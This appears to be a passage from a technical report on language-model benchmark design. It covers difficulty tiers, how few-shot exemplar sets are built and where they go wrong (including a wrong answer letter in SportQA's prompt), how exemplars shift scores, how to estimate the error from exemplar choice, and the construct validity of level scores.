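Factual questions alone can cover a wide range of difficulty. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, describes a system that keeps asking a model for more specialised facts about a topic:

1. It finds a fact in a source, turns it into a question and puts the question to the model.
2. Another language model checks whether the answer contains the fact.
3. If it does, the system picks a concept from the answer and looks for a more specialised fact about it. A model that mentions a type of flu drug, for example, then gets a question about that drug.
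4. The system asks 30 questions at each depth. It multiplies together the accuracies at all depths so far, and stops when the product falls below 20%.

The depths belong to tiers based on the source of the facts. Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing:

| Tier | Typical source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Wikipedia summaries | 92–100% |
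| Textbook | Detailed Wikipedia sections | 52–84% |
| Professional | Professional guidelines and standards | 17–77% |

Scores fell steeply as the level rose, even though every question asks for a fact and the levels were not designed to require different kinds of thinking. A benchmark that compares common facts with specialised scenarios could show the same drop even if the scenarios needed no extra reasoning. The depth of a model's knowledge also varied by subject. One model scored 62% on professional questions about quantum computing but only 20% on those about medicine.

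Each model's next question depends on its last answer, so models get different questions and small differences between their scores mean little. The tier scores are more trustworthy than Sheppert's overall measure of depth, which adds up the products from step 4. The highest reported value of that measure is 7.55, but the same model's tier scores allow a maximum of about 6.3.

### Whether difficulty estimates go out of date

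A difficulty estimated from models' results describes only the models tested. BenchMIRT, for example, tested none released after March 2025. This is a serious limitation, but better models don't necessarily change which questions are harder. If new models improve equally on every question, their estimated abilities rise and the order of difficulty stays the same.

Kordi and colleagues found some support for this. They tested two Qwen3 models that they had not used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy still fell from the easier groups to the harder ones. They also got almost exactly the same order of questions from a random quarter of their original models, which shows that they had enough models but not that the order holds for newer ones.

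The order of difficulty can change if models improve unevenly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of demand scales, knowledge scores depended mainly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step made large gains in logic and mathematics. A calculation that was once harder than recalling an obscure fact could therefore become easier. Difficulty estimates also become less precise once nearly every model gets a question right, as on most of the medical exam.

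Demand ratings avoid some of this because they don't depend on which models have taken the test. *ADELE technical blog*, from the same team, contrasts these ratings with abilities that researchers discover from test results. But the ratings can also become outdated. A question becomes less atypical once people have copied it across the web, and the top of the scale has to be extended as models improve. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scale for questions now rated 5 or above.

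Difficulty estimates based on test results need regular updating with current models, because an old ranking is a weak guide to new ones. For example, the evidence for the order of SportQA's first two levels comes from ten models tested in 2024, and that order may not hold for the models of late 2026. Each round of testing should reuse some earlier questions so that the results remain comparable.

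## The few-shot development set and how it is built

Comparing results over time also requires using the same prompts, and most of a few-shot prompt consists of solved examples. Many designers therefore publish a fixed set of these examples with their test questions. The same examples appear before every question in a task, so a poorly chosen or incorrect one can affect all of a model's answers in that task.

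### Why benchmarks include solved examples

A base model is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given a single question about the offside rule, it may continue with another quiz question or a complaint about referees instead of an answer. If the prompt first shows five questions, each followed by the letter of its answer, the model will most likely complete a sixth with a letter too.

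Researchers used to train a model on thousands of a benchmark's own questions before testing it. Hendrycks and colleagues decided against this for MMLU, partly because a trained model can exploit accidental patterns in the questions. In SportQA's Level 1, for example, a program chose the wrong dates offered as answers. If it often picked dates on both sides of the right one, a model trained on thousands of these questions could learn to rule out the earliest and latest dates without knowing any history. Five exemplars are too few to reveal such a pattern clearly.

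Training on other benchmarks' questions can also raise a score. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on several question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training on question answering can make up for a much smaller size. A score after such training is weaker evidence of what a model learned from general text.

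Exemplars are not the only way to get answers from a base model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MuBench*, mostly did without them by turning each question and option into a natural sentence. For the offside question about 1925, this would give four sentences that differ only in the year. The tester picks the sentence with the lowest perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

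perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

With this kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 44% on MuBench's English version of MMLU, no better than GPT-3 in 2020 with five exemplars. Qwen2.5-72B is a much newer and stronger model, so the method probably underestimates its knowledge by a lot, perhaps because the options never appear together in the prompt.

Developers still use exemplars for base models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, compares base models using five exemplars on MMLU, three on BIG-Bench Hard and eight on GSM8K. Its results table for the finished model doesn't list exemplar counts. A model that has learned to follow instructions can respond to a plain request for an answer letter, so it needs exemplars less.

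### MMLU's five examples and the benchmarks that followed

Hendrycks and colleagues kept MMLU's five exemplars per subject fixed so that everyone would test models the same way. Without a separate validation set, a tester might try ten versions of a prompt on the test questions and report the best score, which would be partly luck. The exemplars can't serve as a validation set because there are so few and the model sees their answers.

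MMCU, a set of 11,900 Chinese exam questions on medicine, law, psychology and education, follows most of this design. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, Zeng (2023) reports five exemplars per topic and 55 in total, which makes 11 topics. But medicine alone has 15 subtasks, and education has eight. The total would fit if each education subtask had its own five exemplars and medicine, law and psychology had five each. A question about parasites would then follow the same exemplars as a question about surgery. MMCU has no validation set, so comparing prompts requires either other questions or the test itself.

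C-Eval, also from 2023, has 13,948 questions from Chinese school, university and professional exams. In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues randomly divided the questions in each of 52 subjects into development, validation and test sets. They published the answers to the first two sets but kept the test answers private, so testers have to submit a model's answers to a website for scoring. The validation set has only about 26 questions per subject, so a subject score near 50% has a standard error of about ten points. The validation score across all subjects is more useful. With five exemplars, GPT-4 scored 69.9% on the full validation set and 68.7% on the test set.

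Each legal task in LegalBench has a base prompt with instructions and zero to eight solved examples, depending on how many examples were available and how long they were. Some tasks involve company statements of one or two pages, so a prompt with several examples would have been too long.

In SportQA, Xia and colleagues provide five exemplars per task. Each Level 2 sport is one task, while each Level 3 sport has four tasks, one each for easy single-hop, hard single-hop, easy multi-hop and hard multi-hop items.

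| Benchmark | Exemplars | Written reasoning | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 per subject | None | 1,540 questions |
| MMCU | 5 per topic | None | None |
| C-Eval | 5 per subject | GPT-4 drafts, with human revisions | 1,346 questions |
| SportQA | 5 per task | Handwritten | None described |

### The main design choices

Five exemplars are usually enough to show the format, but the number isn't special. If each is as long as the test item, five of them make the prompt six times as long. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses five partly to limit computation. Some models also limited prompt length. When five exemplars with reasoning didn't fit, Huang and colleagues removed some, so models with shorter limits saw fewer exemplars than others. Long scenarios make this problem worse, since five exemplars the length of RuleWeaver's scenarios would add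 about 3,750 words to the prompt.

Five items also can't cover every subtopic. The multi-hop American football exemplars in SportQA are all about coaching: when to call a timeout, how two coordinators' jobs differ, why to enforce tackling technique, which play to call, and where to position a linebacker. None is about a referee's decision, although the test includes questions on how officials identify fouls.

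The answer letters should be reasonably balanced, because a model may favour a letter that appears often. If a benchmark's answers are spread evenly over four letters, a random set of five questions includes all four letters only 23% of the time (240 of the 1,024 possible sequences). Huang and colleagues chose their exemplars at random, so about 40 of C-Eval's 52 sets probably lack at least one letter. *OLMES* uses hand-picked sets and avoids combinations such as four As and one B.

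The answers to SportQA's boxing exemplars are B, C, B, C and C. Random selection would give at most two different letters 18% of the time, so this set isn't suspicious, but none of its answers is A or D. In the multiple-select American football prompt, D is correct in only one of the 15 parts.

Designers also have to decide whether to show the reasoning. One MMLU exemplar asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 and gives only the letter for 76. The model has to work out for itself that 100 − 25 is one too few. A C-Eval exemplar, by contrast, shows the whole solution to a chemistry problem. It asks in what ratio to mix an acid of pH 2 with an alkali of pH 13 to get a solution of pH 11. The explanation converts the pH values into concentrations and, for *x* parts of acid and *y* parts of alkali, sets up the equation

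(0.1*y* − 0.01*x*) / (*x* + *y*) = 0.001

The ratio *x*:*y* is therefore 9:1. With different numbers, the same equation solves any similar problem in which some alkali is left over.

For C-Eval, GPT-4 drafted explanations of the known answers, and Huang and colleagues revised them. This saves work, but they also tested GPT-4, and examples in its own style could have given it an advantage. The scores show no sign of this, since GPT-4 led the next-best model by 14.3 points when the examples gave only the answer letters and by 14.1 when they included explanations.

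SportQA's handwritten explanations vary in quality. For a question about how many events the Nordic combined (a skiing competition) had at the 1948 Olympics, the explanation just restates the answer, which is one. It is hard to do much better for an isolated fact, which is a reason to leave reasoning out of fact exemplars. Another explanation reaches the right answer for a wrong reason. It rules out baseball as the sport with a certain pitch size because baseball's playing area is smaller than 50 by 100 yards, but a full-size baseball field is larger.

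An exemplar should not give away the answer to a test item. A program can easily find exact copies, but differently worded questions about the same fact are harder to spot. SportQA's Level 2 is at risk of this second kind of overlap because its designers wrote many questions from the same Wikipedia material. Taking exemplars from a separate training set, as *OLMES* does, avoids removing items from the test set but doesn't rule out such overlap.

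The last choice is whether everyone should use the same exemplars. According to *OLMES*, MMLU's fixed prompt has made its results more reproducible than those of many other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the Open LLM Leaderboard used ten exemplars while another evaluation project, HELM, used none. But the quirks of a fixed set affect every published score, and comparing those scores with each other will not reveal them.

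### Five exemplars for the offside questions

A development set for the three offside questions about 1925, the moment of the offence, and Red 9's attack should show the format and cover all three levels without giving away any answers. This is one possible set:

1. **Fact:** Which of the Laws of the Game covers offside? (A) Law 3 (B) Law 8 (C) Law 11 (D) Law 14. *Answer: C*
2. **Rule:** Which part of the body does not count towards an offside position? (A) Head (B) Knee (C) Foot (D) Arm. *Answer: D*
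3. **Rule:** Where can a player never be in an offside position? (A) The player's own half (B) The opponents' half (C) The opponents' penalty area (D) The opponents' goal area. *Answer: A*
4. **Scenario:** Blue's goalkeeper takes a goal kick. Blue 11, who has only Red's goalkeeper to beat, receives the ball directly and scores. Does the goal count? (A) No, because Blue 11 was offside (B) No, because a defender has to touch a goal kick first (C) Yes, because Blue 11 was behind the ball (D) Yes, because there is no offside directly from a goal kick. *Answer: D*
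5. **Scenario:** Green 6 passes forward to Green 7, who is in White's half, ahead of the ball and past every White player except the goalkeeper. Green 7 controls the ball with the chest. Does the referee stop play? (A) No, because the chest does not count (B) Yes, for offside (C) No, because the pass went forward (D) Yes, for handball. *Answer: B*

The exemplars' answers include all four letters, with D appearing twice. Most of the other design choices are meant to keep the exemplars from giving away test answers. For example, the set omits an obvious fact question, which is when an attacker level with the second-last opponent became onside. The answer is 1990, which is also an option in the test question about 1925, so a model could use the exemplar to rule out that option. The two rule exemplars concern the offside position because the test question about the rule asks when that position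 becomes an offence.

The scenarios have opposite outcomes so that play doesn't continue in both. The fifth exemplar doesn't mention the type of free kick because the Red 9 question asks for it. Both scenarios involve a single kick because the main difficulty in Red 9's attack is deciding whether the throw-in or the header matters. The exemplars give no reasoning because an explanation of the fifth would have to mention when the referee judges a player's position.

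The fourth exemplar is the most debatable. There is no offside directly from a throw-in either, so this exemplar could push a model towards the first wrong option in the Red 9 question. To avoid this, a designer could write a scenario about a player who stands in an offside position but takes no part in play.

### A wrong letter in SportQA's prompt

Xia and colleagues print the American football prompt in full, and its third exemplar contains a mistake. The main question asks why a high school coach might insist on strict tackling technique. Option A is to win more games, and option B is to reduce the risk of injury. The explanation supports B by stating that strict technique mainly prevents injuries, especially concussions, but then gives A as the correct answer.

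A mistake like this can do more damage than a wrong answer key in the test. GPT-4's percentages imply that the test had 33 easy and 32 hard multi-hop items on American football, so a wrong key for one item changes the easy or hard score by at most about three points. A faulty exemplar is one of the five examples shown before every item in its task. In this one, the reasoning supports one option, but the answer given is the letter of another. A model that copied the pattern could reason correctly and still get no credit for an item.

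The published scores show no obvious harm. With five exemplars and written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 14 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones correctly, one more in each group than with exemplars that gave only answers. Its multi-hop scores in this setting were higher for American football than for any of the other five sports. But the answers-only prompt may have contained the same wrong letter, and there are no results for a corrected prompt. The wrong letter could also be a misprint that was never in the prompt the models received.

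The second exemplar in the same prompt has a less obvious fault. The question is how the jobs of the offensive and defensive coordinators *differ*, but two of the three options marked correct describe something that both coordinators do. A model could plausibly learn from this to select every true statement, including those that don't answer the question. Doing so would lower its accuracy in a multiple-select format.

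SportQA's answers-only prompt for Level 1 also has a gap. Its last exemplar is a question about how many points a touchdown scores, with the answer left blank. If the models saw the prompt in this form, they received four solved examples followed by an unanswered question.

A simple check would catch the tackling mistake. Someone who has not seen the answer key reads the question and the explanation, with the final letter removed, and chooses the option that the explanation supports. If that choice differs from the key, either the explanation or the key needs correcting. The check would not catch the problem with the coordinators, because the explanation and the key agree in that case.

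### When an exemplar shows how to solve the test

A fact-level example shows a model little more than the format, because knowing that Law 11 covers offside doesn't help it recall the year 1925. At the scenario level, a solved case can also show the model how to solve the next one.

Suppose the fifth offside exemplar included this explanation: find the last team-mate to play the ball, then check where the receiver was at that moment. A model that would otherwise have judged Red 9 from the throw-in could follow these steps and get the question right. Its scenario score would rise while its fact score stayed the same, so the gap between the levels would narrow, even though the exemplar did not change what the model knew about offside before the test.

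The same could happen with C-Eval's chemistry equation, or with the SportQA exemplar about protecting a late lead. That exemplar explains that incomplete passes stop the clock and that a quarterback kneel will not gain the two yards the team needs. Both points would help with other questions about the end of a close game. RuleArena's solved baggage example probably helped GPT-4o in the same way.

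A scenario level is usually meant to test whether a model can find a method by itself. A high score after worked examples is weaker evidence of this than of the ability to follow a method the model has just seen. Students do prepare for exams with past papers, and picking up a method from a single example is a real ability that benchmark designers may want to measure.

Giving only the letters reduces the problem, though a capable model may still work out the method from a solved case. The exemplars could also come from an unrelated subject. A scenario about a tennis serve could show the length and layout of a question without showing how to judge offside. A tester could run the offside scenarios twice, first with tennis exemplars and then with offside exemplars. The difference between the two scores would roughly estimate how much the offside exemplars help beyond showing the format. For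 a base model, this is a better comparison than a test with no exemplars, where it might fail simply by not answering with a letter.

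## How much a few examples change the score

Adding five examples to the prompt has changed some published scores by more than 20 points and others hardly at all. The size of the change depends on the model, the kind of question, and how the tester reads the answers.

### Two early gains

In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.9% with five. With 14,079 test questions, a six-point gain is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues read the answer from the model's letter probabilities in both conditions, so trouble extracting answers can't explain the gain either. Five solved astronomy questions provide very little knowledge of astronomy, so most of the gain probably came from making the task clearer to a base model.

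GPT-3.5's gain on SportQA's Level 1 appears much larger. With chain of thought in both conditions, adding exemplars raised the score from 49.04% to 71.97%. The score reached 74.74% with five exemplars that showed only answers, but that 26-point gain also includes the effect of dropping chain of thought. Based on the first comparison, the exemplars account for about 23 of the 26 points.

The scores that Xia and colleagues published also allow the same comparison at the other levels. These are the changes in percentage points when a prompt with chain of thought gained five exemplars, with Level 3 in the last four columns:

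| Model | Facts (Level 1) | Rules (Level 2) | Single-hop, easy | Single-hop, hard | Multi-hop, easy | Multi-hop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | −2.3 | −0.8 | +5.3 | +17.2 | −5.6 | −0.4 |
| PaLM 2 | +6.9 | +8.7 | −0.8 | −6.1 | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +22.9 | +15.5 | −2.8 | −0.4 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | +5.0 | +9.8 | +6.5 | +9.0 | +2.4 | +0.4 |

Each Level 3 group has only about 245 test questions, so changes of a few points there could be luck. The change in GPT-3.5's results was much larger. Without exemplars, it scored 49.0% on facts and 49.2% on easy single-hop scenarios, but with five exemplars, it scored 26 points higher on facts than on those scenarios.

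The examples can't have given GPT-3.5 the answers to some 460 more questions about sports history. The model must already have been able to answer many of them, but either the first prompt didn't elicit the answers or the tester didn't recognize them.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a reading problem of this kind on GSM8K's word problems. Their prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the text. A model that correctly boxed 6 and then mentioned the 21 trees in the question would get no credit. Models given exemplars ended with the answer more often, so the programs read more of their answers correctly. Once Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, models scored higher without exemplars than with them.

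Under the old scoring, exemplars helped even when their questions and solutions were replaced with "xxx" and only the closing phrase, "So the answer is", was kept. This suggests that much of the apparent gain in reasoning was a gain in formatting. After the scoring was corrected, exemplars still helped some weak or old models, such as Llama 2 7B.

Trouble reading GPT-3.5's answers could explain part of its low score on SportQA's factual questions, but not the whole pattern. Level 3 answers can contain several letters, which should make them harder to read, yet examples didn't raise the score there.

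### Early experiments on order, labels and wording

The best-known experiments on exemplars date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly used GPT-2, GPT-3 and models of similar strength. Their numbers don't apply to current models, but the experiments showed several ways exemplars can change a score without changing the model's knowledge.

The order of the examples can change the score. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four film-review snippets labelled positive or negative and tried all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on new reviews, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model could work badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Larger models were less sensitive to order on film reviews, but order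 still mattered on some other tasks.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) partly explains why the order of the exemplars matters. Depending on that order, a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on the same task ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that were common in the exemplars, and especially answers that appeared near the end. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words that were common in its training data.

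They measured these biases by replacing the test question with "N/A", which has no right answer. In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Dividing later probabilities by these two numbers corrects for the bias. If a real review gets 58% positive and 42% negative, the adjusted values are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. SportQA's boxing exemplars, whose answers end in two Cs, could have produced a similar bias towards C in a model of that period.

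In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 exemplars and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Scores across 26 datasets fell by only zero to five points, with an average drop of 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the text of the exemplars with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. The models seem to have used exemplars mainly to learn what the questions and answers looked like.

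This is mildly reassuring about the wrong letter in SportQA's American football prompt. But the examples in that experiment contained no written reasoning, and later work found that larger models can learn changed labels from the prompt. A strong model may therefore be more likely than a weak one to copy a mistake.

The wording around the exemplars also affects the score. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) compared about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. Researchers had normally picked the best wording by testing it on many extra labelled questions, so a "five-shot" score can depend on hundreds of solved questions that never appear in the prompt. The paper instead used only the five exemplars, hiding one at a time and checking how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. The wordings chosen this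 way scored five to seven points below the best ones.

### Whether exemplars help newer models

The choice and order of examples still affect scores, though usually less than in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation in scores averaged 2.3 points when the set changed and 2.0 when only the order changed. On MMLU, the spread between sets was 0.9 to 1.8 points for most models, but 9.3 for Gemma 3 27B.

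Examples can lower the scores of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models problems closely related to each test question, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered accuracy by four to eight points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but every model did worse on both benchmarks.

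A good example can mislead a model. In one failure, the solved problem did not allow two neighbouring chairs to be chosen. The test problem allowed neighbours, as long as no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example. Familiar rules cause similar interference, but here the familiar rule came from the prompt.

Solved problems did help when Wang and colleagues had models compare a solved problem with the new one, extract a general strategy, and then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's AIME score rose from 34% to 48%. The method takes several steps and more computation, so its results are not comparable with ordinary few-shot scores.

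Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found mixed effects in more recent models. They used logic problems that come in levels according to the number of reasoning steps. These are the accuracies with no exemplars and with eight:

| Model | Medium, none | Medium, eight | Hard, none | Hard, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 65.5% | 85.2% | 61.5% | 70.2% |
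| Gemma 4 31B | 90.2% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8% | 86.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.0% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Few-shot examples helped every model on the medium problems, but two of the four did slightly worse on the hard ones. The gap between the levels also depended partly on the prompt. With examples, it grew from 4 points to 15 for Gemma 4 4B and shrank from 7 to 5 for Qwen3.5 27B.

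Qiu and colleagues also showed that correct exemplars can still be a bad choice. They edited film reviews so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and changed the labels to match. When all 32 exemplars were edited this way, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Offside exemplars that were all exceptions would carry the same risk for a weak model.

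Some tasks depend on a convention that only examples can convey. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of approval, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The line between the top two levels is partly arbitrary, and examples can show where the labellers drew it. A question about when the offside rule changed involves no such convention, so examples can add less.

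### What current model reports do

Some developers now publish base models' zero-shot scores alongside their few-shot scores. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares base models on MMLU with no exemplars and with five. Five exemplars raised most scores by one to four points but lowered one model's from 77.4% to 71.9%. A reader who saw only the five-shot results would not know that this model did better without exemplars.

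Practice varies more for finished models. *MobileMoE* (2026), a report on small models for phones, uses the same number of examples for base and finished models and tests the finished ones with their reasoning mode off. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek tested its R1 reasoning model without examples because few-shot prompts could lower its scores. OpenAI's guidance for its reasoning models advises against chain-of-thought prompts.

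The number of examples in the prompt can differ within one table. *MobileMoE* uses 25 for ARC's Challenge Set and none for its Easy Set, so the difference between those scores reflects both the harder questions and the different prompt. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) includes a five-shot MMLU score in a table of zero-shot results because five-shot is the testing software's default for MMLU.

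### Why a larger test does not remove the error

*Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* reports MMLU scores with a standard error of ±0.4 points. That error accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not in which exemplars the designers chose. One model scored 23.1%, almost five standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. This may be because the model favours one letter that is correct slightly less than a quarter of the time, and exemplars can influence which letter a model favours.

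A fuller estimate of the error has two parts. For a score *s* on *n* items, averaged over *m* randomly chosen exemplar sets, the variance is roughly

variance = *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *σ*²/*m*

where *σ* is the standard deviation between sets. The standard error is the square root of the total. Adding test items shrinks only the first part, because every item follows the same exemplars. If they push a model towards option C, they do so on the ten-thousandth question as well as the first.

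Suppose a model scores 50% on 980 items, the number in SportQA's Level 3 test, and the standard deviation between sets is three points. With one set, the variance is

0.5 × 0.5/980 + 0.03²/1 = 0.000255 + 0.0009 = 0.001155

The standard error is therefore 3.4 points, compared with 1.6 if the tester ignores the exemplars. Here is the effect of adding items or sets:

| Items | Exemplar sets | Standard error |
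|---|---|---|
| 980 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 9,800 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 980 | 5 | 2.1 points |
| 980 | 10 | 1.9 points |
| 9,800 | 10 | 1.1 points |

Ten times as many questions reduce the error by less than half a point, while four more sets reduce it by 1.3 points.

Three points is a high estimate for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested on MMLU. Some of the spread they measured would also disappear on a larger test, because a new prompt turns many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right. In one of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B missed 92 GSM8K questions only when it had no exemplars and 91 others only when it had eight. The change affected 183 of 1,319 questions, but the number of correct answers differed by one. If answers changed at random at that rate, they would produce a spread of about 1.2 points on the 500 questions that Li and colleagues used.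 The *σ* in the formula should include only the spread that would remain however many questions the test had.

SportQA's Level 3 has 24 tasks, each with its own five exemplars. If each task's score varied by three points between sets of exemplars, and the tasks were equal in size and independent, the overall score would vary by 3/√24, or 0.6 points. If the prompts shared a fault, such as the same misleading layout, the overall score would vary by the full three points. MMLU's overall score similarly varies less than its score for a single subject because it uses 57 sets.

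*EffiReason-Bench* (2025) uses the same fixed lists of exemplars for all models and methods to eliminate sampling variance, but any error due to the chosen list stays in every score, as with MMLU's fixed prompt. That error would cancel in a comparison only if the list helped or hurt all the models equally, but Lu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the exemplar orders that suited two sizes of GPT-3.

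### Reporting the best of several runs

Xia and colleagues report the best result from several runs for each model and prompt. The best of several noisy results is too high on average, even if each run is unbiased. If the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed, the best of two exceeds the mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54.

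How much this matters for SportQA depends on what changed between runs. Xia and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so repeating the same prompt should give nearly the same answers. If the standard deviation was 0.3 points, the best of five would be about 0.35 points too high. If the runs used different exemplars or wordings and the standard deviation was three points, the best of five would be about 3.5 points too high.

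Reporting the best of several runs also distorts comparisons between models, because it raises the score more for a model whose scores vary a lot or that has more runs. It distorts comparisons between levels too, since scores can vary more on a small or strictly scored level than on a large one. Publishing the average of the runs would remove the bias, and publishing all of them would also show the spread.

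Choosing the best prompt is legitimate if the tester chooses it on separate questions and then runs the test once. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders of the examples on 1,000 development questions. With the best order, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.7% on the test questions of DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, compared with an average of 32.6% across all orders. The higher score is a fair measure of what the model can do with a well-tuned prompt, provided the tester reports that the tuning used 1,000 questions with known answers. The best order for one mathematics benchmark was no better than average on another, so a tester would have to repeat the search for each task.

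### Better ways to report few-shot scores

The simplest improvement is to draw several exemplar sets at random and report the average score with an interval that covers both kinds of error. In the example with 980 items, a 95% interval is about ±6.7 points with one set and ±4.1 with five. Many benchmarks already have enough questions. MMLU's validation set has about 27 per subject, enough for five more sets of five. SportQA's Level 3 has more than 2,500 items that Xia and colleagues did not test, but someone would have to write the reasoning for any used in chain-of-thought prompts.

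Testing with five sets normally takes five runs, but a tester can use just one run by drawing a new random set for each question. The effects of the sets then average out across the test, and the standard error in the example falls to about 1.6 points. But this single run doesn't show how much the score depends on the set, which is useful to know for a model like Gemma 3 27B.

Reporting a zero-shot score beside the few-shot score shows how much the exemplars contributed. The two prompts should differ only in the exemplars. GPT-3.5's apparent 26-point gain on SportQA comes from two prompts that also differ in other ways. The tester should also count the answers that the scoring program could not parse and check a sample of those it marked wrong. Otherwise, a formatting problem can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge, as happened on GSM8K. A graded benchmark needs both scores at every level,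 because exemplars can raise the score at one level without changing it at another.

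## From a level score to a claim about understanding

Suppose a model scores 90% on a level made up of offside scenarios, and somebody concludes that it understands the offside rule. Even if the tester has corrected for guessing and tried several sets of exemplars, that conclusion depends on an argument:

1. The questions represent the level, and their answer keys are right.
2. The model reached its answers by the intended route, which for a scenario means working out how the rule applies.
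3. Success that would show understanding in a person also shows it in a model.
4. So the model understands offside well enough to decide scenarios.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Because validity is a matter of degree, a weak premise in the argument from a level score to a claim about understanding reduces the support for that claim but may not remove it.

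### Whether the questions represent the level

If 80 of 100 offside questions were about throw-ins, a model that had learned only the throw-in exception could score 80%. To avoid this, designers have to decide what range of situations the level covers before choosing questions from it.

Many benchmark designers skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Designers reused data from other benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and took questions from human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what their designers claimed. These percentages are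 approximate, because when a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A benchmark that reuses an exam also keeps choices that the exam's writers made for other reasons. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

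A contested definition does less harm if the claim is narrow. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of the ability to answer grade-school mathematics questions, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, a score of 90% on the offside level might be enough to say that a model decides typical attacks correctly, but not that it understands the laws of football.

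The premise also depends on correct answer keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of a subset of MMLU, in which reviewers traced questions to their original sources where they could and labelled each error by type. They found a non-negligible share of errors, which were hard to correct automatically even with the labels.

Wrong answer keys weaken a claim that a model failed more than a claim that it succeeded, because they take points away from a model that gives the correct answer. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model that matches wrong keys unusually often may have seen them in training, although it could also share a common misconception.

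Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a way to find suspicious questions without rereading the whole test. A tester looks for questions on which success is weakly or negatively correlated with the score on the rest of the benchmark. SportQA's question with the 13-player basketball team would probably stand out, since a model that knows basketball would answer five. The method requires results for every question, which developers don't consistently release, so Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection called OpenEval. A person still has to read each flagged question, because a sound question with a clever trap could show the same pattern.

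### Whether the answers come by the intended route

Contamination is more damaging at some levels than at others. A model that has memorised the question about 1925 and its answer can recall that fact, which is what the question was meant to test, though its score may exaggerate how many other facts it can recall. But a memorised verdict on Red 9's attack is no evidence that the model can apply the rule.

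The more answers a model has memorized, the more its scenario score can overstate its accuracy on the other scenarios. Suppose it scores 90% on 100 scenarios. If it has memorized the answers to 40 scenarios, it got 50 of the other 60 right, or 83%. If it has memorized 70, it got only 20 of the other 30 right, or 67%.

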